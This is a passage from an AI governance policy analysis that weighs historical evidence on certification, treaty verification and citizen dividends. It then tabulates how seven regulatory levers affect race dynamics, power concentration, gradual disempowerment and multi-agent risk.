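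The record for certificates and interaction rules is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Market circuit breakers have at least worked as designed. They stopped trading on US stock exchanges four times in March 2020, for 15 minutes each, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

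Two treaties show the importance of verification. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out nearly all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When emissions of one banned gas rose again in the 2010s, scientists detected the increase in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China. A secret AI project would leave no such trace, so inspectors would have to rely on evidence from chips, electricity use and informants.

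Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut that year's payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. The dividend has given residents real income, but the cut shows that a government can reduce such payments when its budget is tight.

### The seven levers and the four risks

In the grid, a dagger (†) marks the 18 of 28 entries that rest on argument alone. The other ten have at least some support from data, experiments, incidents or experience in other industries, though often only for part of the claim.

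| Lever | Race dynamics | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment | Multi-agent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on training compute | Slow it somewhat: developers can't outspend rivals, but many new algorithms need few chips | Mixed: leaders can't gain by scale, but may keep the strong models they have † | Delay it slightly: existing models can still replace workers † | Almost no effect: even simple trading and pricing programs have caused harm |
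| Licensing and entity-based regulation | Slows it at home: large rivals have the same duties, as in aviation | Mixed: inspectors can see who controls a model, but fixed costs favour large firms † | Almost no effect: it leaves out most employers and agencies that use AI † | Reduces accidents among one company's own agents, which that company can isolate |
| Liability | Slows it a little: carelessness costs more, but no court can blame the race itself † | Almost no effect: governments often have immunity, and lawful control injures nobody † | Almost no effect: there is no single defendant or causal link † | Reduces accidents that investigators can trace to someone |
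| Competition law and ownership rules | May speed it up: more firms have a close rival † | Reduce it by adding owners, though firms can merge again | Almost no effect: competing owners also replace workers † | Mixed: less monoculture, but different kinds of agent may clash |
| Agent identifiers and interaction rules | No direct effect: developers compete as before † | Little effect, and a registry could help a government watch its critics † | No direct effect, though records could show where agents replace people † | Reduce it most directly: they identify who is responsible and can pause interactions |
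| International agreements | Reduce it most directly, if countries can verify that rivals comply | Mixed: they may prevent a decisive lead, but give the leading states more control † | Delay it slightly: countries have less reason to automate to keep up † | Little effect, unless countries also agree on rules for agents † |
| Measures that preserve human influence | Little effect, and countries that adopt AI slowly may fear falling behind † | Reduce it: leaders still need people who can refuse † | Reduce it most directly, but governments can cut payments and approval can become a formality | Reduce it a little: human approval can interrupt a chain reaction † |
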